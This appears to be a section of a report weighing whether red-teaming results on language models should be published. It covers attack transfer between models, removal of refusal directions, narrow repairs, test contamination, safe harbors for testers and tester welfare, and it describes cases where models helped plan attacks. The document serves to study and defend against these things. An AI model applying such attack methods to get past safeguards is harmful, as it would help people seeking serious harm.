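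Jordan took the harmful requests from public test sets, so hiding them would have protected nobody. Only the models' replies were new, but withholding them prevents readers from checking whether the judges labelled them correctly. Readers can't recreate the replies exactly either, because eight of the nine model names Jordan used don't refer to a fixed version. Anyone who repeats the experiment will be testing whatever version the company offers at the time.

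Wan and colleagues made the opposite choice and published the replies to harmful requests. Their paper is about judges that disagree over the same reply, and readers need to see the replies to tell which judge was right. The replies also came from two old open models that anyone can download and attack. One of the paper's two attacks removed a model's internal refusal direction, and the researchers did not release the altered weights. Those weights are more dangerous than the text because the replies cover a fixed list of 520 requests, while an altered model would answer many others.

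One reply in Feffer and colleagues' study contained working technical detail about a poison. They printed enough to show this but ended the excerpt before any steps that someone could follow. Researchers and the safety teams of affected developers can request the full collection, and Feffer and colleagues promise to notify the developers of the five open models before any release. They argue that the paper itself gives attackers little help because the attack method and the original instructions were already public.

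According to Bot Mutiny, GAO assigned each product a letter at random. The letters hide which product planned a bombing and which planned an attack on the electrical grid. But GAO named all four products, so readers still know that each one failed.

### The case for publishing

Ganguli and colleagues wanted openness to become the norm, so that researchers could learn about failures and fix them faster. They observed that most organisations have strong reasons to keep data about failures private, because it is offensive and may embarrass them. They expected this problem to get worse as more capable models produce worse failures.

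They also considered the cost. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Few university groups could afford to collect such data again. An earlier public collection of about 5,000 conversations had already helped other researchers, including the DeepMind group that used it to compare its automated questions with human ones.

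#### What others did with the data

DeepMind's STAR comparison and the 2026 simulations by Feffer and colleagues both drew on what Anthropic published. Samvelyan and colleagues mention that Meta used Anthropic's harmlessness data to train the Llama 2 chat models. Publication therefore helped another company train its defences, as supporters of publication had hoped, though this doesn't show how much safer the data made Llama 2.

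Published requests also let outsiders find mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that some supposedly forbidden requests were allowed, which they could not have done if the original researchers had published only a success rate. Comparisons between models depend on shared requests too. Jordan could send the same prompts to six models only because other groups had published their test sets.

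#### Pressure on companies

Some evidence suggests that publication can also push a company to act. Meta removed the passages on romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them, but those were written rules, not failure cases. All four companies in GAO's tests said they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring, though they may have planned the changes anyway.

Testing in private doesn't guarantee a response either. None of the six exercises examined in the 2024 critique of "security theater" led a company to hold back its model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that independent findings also give regulators evidence beyond the companies' own accounts. It cites an audit in which leading developers met an average of only 25% of the transparency criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation. It adds that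 no company had published reproducible evidence of how well its safeguards worked.

### The case against publishing

#### Reuse by people who mean harm

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that someone could use the red-teaming attacks they released to train a deliberately harmful model or to find a weakness that still existed in a product. They pointed to GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher trained on posts from a notoriously racist web forum and released in June 2022. GPT-4chan shows that one person can build a hateful model from public text, but because it wasn't trained on failure cases, it isn't evidence that releasing red-teaming data leads to misuse. It may even suggest that withholding such data does little to stop this kind of project.

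There is better evidence that published attacks could work on other models. Samvelyan and colleagues searched for attacks against each of four small open models, then tried those attacks on other models, with four tries per attack. On average, about half as many attacks worked on the other models as on the original target. Of the attacks developed against Llama 3, 66% worked on GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Attacks developed against weakly defended models transferred less well, and only 1% of those developed against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2.

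A developer that fixes its own model therefore hasn't made a failure case safe to publish, because the same request may work on a competitor's model. These transfer rates are from 2024 and show what attackers could do, not what anyone did. The argument against publication would be stronger with examples of people using attacks from a released collection on a product. The six studies don't provide any, and a paper that announces a release can't report what happens afterwards.

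The risk also depends on how much the case adds to what is already public. Publishing one of the attack plans from GAO's tests would save an attacker the work of assembling it, even though the facts in it weren't new. Publishing an insult gives bigots nothing they couldn't write themselves, although it may hurt the people who read it.

Ganguli and colleagues also candidly listed the risk that people might pick out the nastiest examples and give Anthropic bad press. Bad press hurts the company, but it can benefit the public if the model really did behave badly. When a company withholds failure cases and cites safety, outsiders can't easily tell whether the decision was based on safety or fear of embarrassment.

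#### Repairs that cover only the example

A company can respond to a published failure by training its model to refuse that request and very similar ones. The published case then stops working, but the underlying weakness may remain.

An experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues shows how misleading the result can be. They ran their search 15 times against Llama 2 7B and collected 1,500 attacks. They trained the model to refuse the 1,200 attacks from 12 of the runs and kept the 300 from the other three as a test. Then they ran the whole search again on the retrained model.

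| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 attacks kept for the test | 92% | 0.3% |
| A new search against the retrained model | 92% | 39% |
| A different attack method, on another set of requests | 14% | 0% |

The repair looks almost perfect on the 300 saved attacks. The model had never seen those attacks, but they came from searches against its old version, so they targeted weaknesses that the training had just addressed. The new search, which could adapt, still found a working attack for 39 of the 100 cells in the grid. A company that checked its repair only against old cases would have missed most of the remaining problem.

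However, besides blocking the examples, the training cut the new search's success by more than half and completely stopped a different attack method on the test. The model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Publishing varied cases may therefore lead to broader repairs than publishing a single striking one. This was a laboratory experiment on a small model, and it can't show how often companies stop at a narrow repair.

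#### Test items in the training data

Published test items can end up in the web text that developers train on, as Dodge and colleagues found in C4. Developers may also train on failure cases deliberately, which is one reason to publish them. In both cases, the published items are no longer a fair test of the models trained on them.

Researchers have used Anthropic's data both to train models and to test them. Samvelyan and colleagues used it to score Llama 2's safety before and after training the model further, although Meta had already trained the model on data from the same collection. The score rose from 0.883 to 0.897. Even if Meta's training data didn't include the test examples, the model had probably learned what requests in that collection look like, so a good score is weak evidence of how safely it handles other kinds of requests.

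The size of the distortion depends on how many items have leaked. Suppose a share $\ell$ of the test items was in the training data. If the model fails on a share $g$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the measured failure rate is

$$\ell g+(1-\ell)f$$

In a hypothetical example, a test set has 400 requests, 300 of which have leaked. The model fails on 2% of the leaked requests and 20% of the others, so it fails on 26 requests (6 + 20), or 6.5% of the set. The published result would make the model look about three times as safe as it is on new requests.

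Testers can guard against this by publishing some of their cases and keeping a random sample of the rest private. If a later model fails on 6.5% of the published cases but 20% of the private ones, either the published cases have leaked into its training data or the company has fixed only those failures. The private cases stay useful only if testers use them sparingly, because the company receives a copy of each one sent to its commercial model.

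### Between full release and secrecy

#### Rates without the text

The most cautious option is to report which kinds of request the model failed on and how often, but not the requests or replies. This gives attackers very little. Readers also have to trust the judge, although judges often disagree about the replies that matter most.

A report that omits the text of failure cases can still include enough detail for readers to interpret the rate. Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harm, the judge's instructions and version, and the score that counts as a success. They suggest using a second judge to check any conclusion that compares models.

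Feffer and colleagues offer a similar compromise for the instructions given to testers. If the exact wording might help an attacker, a report can instead describe the instructions along the thirteen dimensions in their review. Neither list includes the number of different requests or the number of tries for each, both of which readers need to calculate a margin of error.

#### Access on request

Feffer and colleagues chose an arrangement that lets qualified people, but not the public, read the full text and recheck the labels. If researchers decide who qualifies, they could turn critics away, so a neutral body would be more credible. Ganguli and colleagues felt in 2022 that they had made their decision about release "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum, even though they had consulted academics and representatives of three companies, who mostly favoured release.

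#### Delayed release

In software security, testers commonly tell a program's maker about a fault and allow time for a fix before publishing. GAO's tests followed a similar timetable, whatever the reason. GAO dated its report October 16 and released it to the public a month later. By then the companies had had months to change their products.

Because of the delay, Google could easily reply that GAO had tested earlier models. Testers can prepare for this objection by repeating the tests just before publication and reporting both results. If the failure persists, the objection no longer applies, and if it is gone, readers learn that the repair worked, at least for those requests.

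Delaying publication works less well for open models. Their developer can release a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it indefinitely. Notifying the developers first, as Feffer and colleagues intend to do, therefore helps protect only future versions. A long delay could do harm if it left companies using the old version unaware of the problem.

#### Reporting to the developer

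A private report reaches the people who can retrain the model, without informing attackers. But companies have often designed their reporting schemes for ordinary security faults. When OpenAI opened a bug bounty in 2023, it excluded complaints about what its models wrote. In 2024, Anthropic began paying invited testers for jailbreaks that worked across many subjects, but not for isolated violations or over-refusals.

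In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group proposed a broader system. It would include a standard form for reporting flaws, rules for how researchers should behave while testing, and company disclosure schemes that cover many kinds of flaw and give testers legal protection. They also proposed shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it affects. The transfer results above support that last idea, because a tester who reports a failure to one developer may leave several others exposed.

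A useful report of a content-policy failure would identify the rule and whether the model broke it or applied it too strictly. It would give the date, product and account type, since a teenager's account may have different safeguards. It would also include how many times the tester sent the request and how many times the model failed. Without these counts, the developer might try the request once, see a correct answer and close the report, even if the model fails half the time. A similar request that the model handles correctly would help show the developer where the behaviour changes.

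A company can ignore a failure that is reported only in private, and a fixed publication date gives it a reason to act. For most violations, a tester could reasonably report the full case privately, then after a set period publish the failure rate and the kind of wording that caused it, leaving out any text that would give practical help with serious harm. Over-refusals need less caution, so testers can usually publish them in full, except for the sample they keep for later tests.

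### Whether testers have permission

A company's terms of service usually require users to follow its usage policy, so the company can close the account of a user who breaks the policy, or sue them. This puts independent testers in an awkward position, because testing a content policy means trying to make the model violate it.

Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without a warning, an explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can also end other research that depends on it. They describe several ways in which the fear of this distorts research:

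- Researchers postpone a study until someone else has tried something similar without being punished.
- They choose milder subjects, or test text when images would be more revealing.
- They share sensitive findings only with people they know, so the public learns late or not at all.

These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from easier access. They show that the problem exists but not how common it is. A survey could also miss much of it, because studies that researchers were afraid to start leave no record.

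#### The safe-harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments, a legal safe harbor and a technical one. A company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. It needs to offer both because each commitment protects researchers from only one of these risks.

One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers, and the proposal includes two ways to address this. A company could let universities or non-profit organisations decide who receives a protected account, since the company itself might favour friendly researchers. Or it could suspend accounts as usual but give researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vetting researchers in advance prevents interruptions, but it may exclude capable people who don't belong to an institution. Anyone can appeal, though their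 research stops while the company considers the case.

In their view, existing access programmes don't solve the problem because companies choose who takes part, applicants without connections may never hear back, and companies differ greatly in how they respond to reports.

Some of these difficulties remained in 2026. Feffer and colleagues had permission to test one family of commercial models and asked several other organisations to let them test theirs. None replied, so the researchers did not test those models and relied mainly on open ones, whose licences allow such tests. Researchers who ask first may end up studying the models with the fewest users. Jordan tested nine commercial models through the companies' official interfaces, but did not search for attacks and sent each harmful request only once. GAO tested covertly, and one company suspended its account.

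Testers also have limited protection from prosecution. In 2022 the US Department of Justice advised prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for or correcting a security flaw. A tester who checks whether a chatbot writes racist jokes isn't clearly looking for a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues wanted to extend the protection to testing for any behaviour that a usage policy forbids. The department's policy also doesn't prevent a company from closing a tester's account or suing.

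#### Tests that could be crimes

A company's promise cannot protect a tester who breaks the criminal law. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. US federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess such images and has no general exception for people testing AI, so a tester who gets a model to generate one could be committing an offence. The risk is greatest with image generators, but it can also affect tests of language models because some countries, including Canada, ban certain written material.

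Testers can avoid producing the material by checking whether the model refuses at an earlier stage, or by testing the safeguard classifier alone. Both methods are indirect, since a model that refuses the opening request might accept a different one, and a classifier may behave differently when it works alongside the model.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed changing its Crime and Policing Bill so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test, without committing an offence, whether models can produce abuse images. This resembles the vetting in a safe harbor, except that the state would choose the testers and the law would protect them. Most independent researchers would still be excluded, which seems an acceptable drawback for this kind of material.

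### Harm to testers and reviewers

Red teaming can also harm the people who do it. They may spend hours inventing cruel requests and reading the answers, much as content moderators read what users post. Before their exercise, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed content moderation professionals and adopted several of their recommendations. They warned testers clearly about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and encouraged them to take breaks and alternate with less upsetting work.

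The reviewers, who had to read other people's attacks, received more protection. They could preview a conversation and skip it. They belonged to a small group with a chat channel for talking to one another and to the researchers. They earned an hourly wage of at least $20, because the professionals had warned that quotas add to the stress. Most of the testers received a fixed payment for each set of conversations.

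Anthropic then asked the reviewers how the work had made them feel, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very).

| Feeling | Average | Feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset | 0.31 | Attentive | 1.73 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 | Active | 1.33 |
| Nervous | 0.24 | Alert | 1.02 |
| Afraid | 0.24 | Determined | 0.98 |
| Hostile | 0.16 | Inspired | 0.92 |

The averages are reassuring, but they come from only 49 responses by 15 people. The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it out irregularly, so someone who found the work distressing might have stopped before answering. An average can also hide a serious reaction. For example, three ratings of 4 for "upset", three of 1 and 43 of 0 would average 0.31. An organiser who wants to protect people should look at the highest ratings as well as the average, and survey participants again some weeks later.

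Automated search reduces the need for people to write attacks, but someone still has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues used models to write and judge their attacks, but they still read descriptions of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed a sample. Publishing failure cases in full exposes readers to such material too, which Ganguli and colleagues listed as a drawback of their release. A content warning like the one Wan and colleagues planned helps, and so would a preview like the one Anthropic gave its reviewers.

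Protecting testers from upsetting subjects can reduce coverage. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common topics in Anthropic's red-teaming attacks, and testers may have avoided them because they were free to. An exercise that assigns topics, as STAR did, can fill such gaps only by asking people to work on material they might not have chosen. Organisers can recruit specialists who agree to the topic in advance and let them withdraw without losing pay. They should also record which topics people declined.
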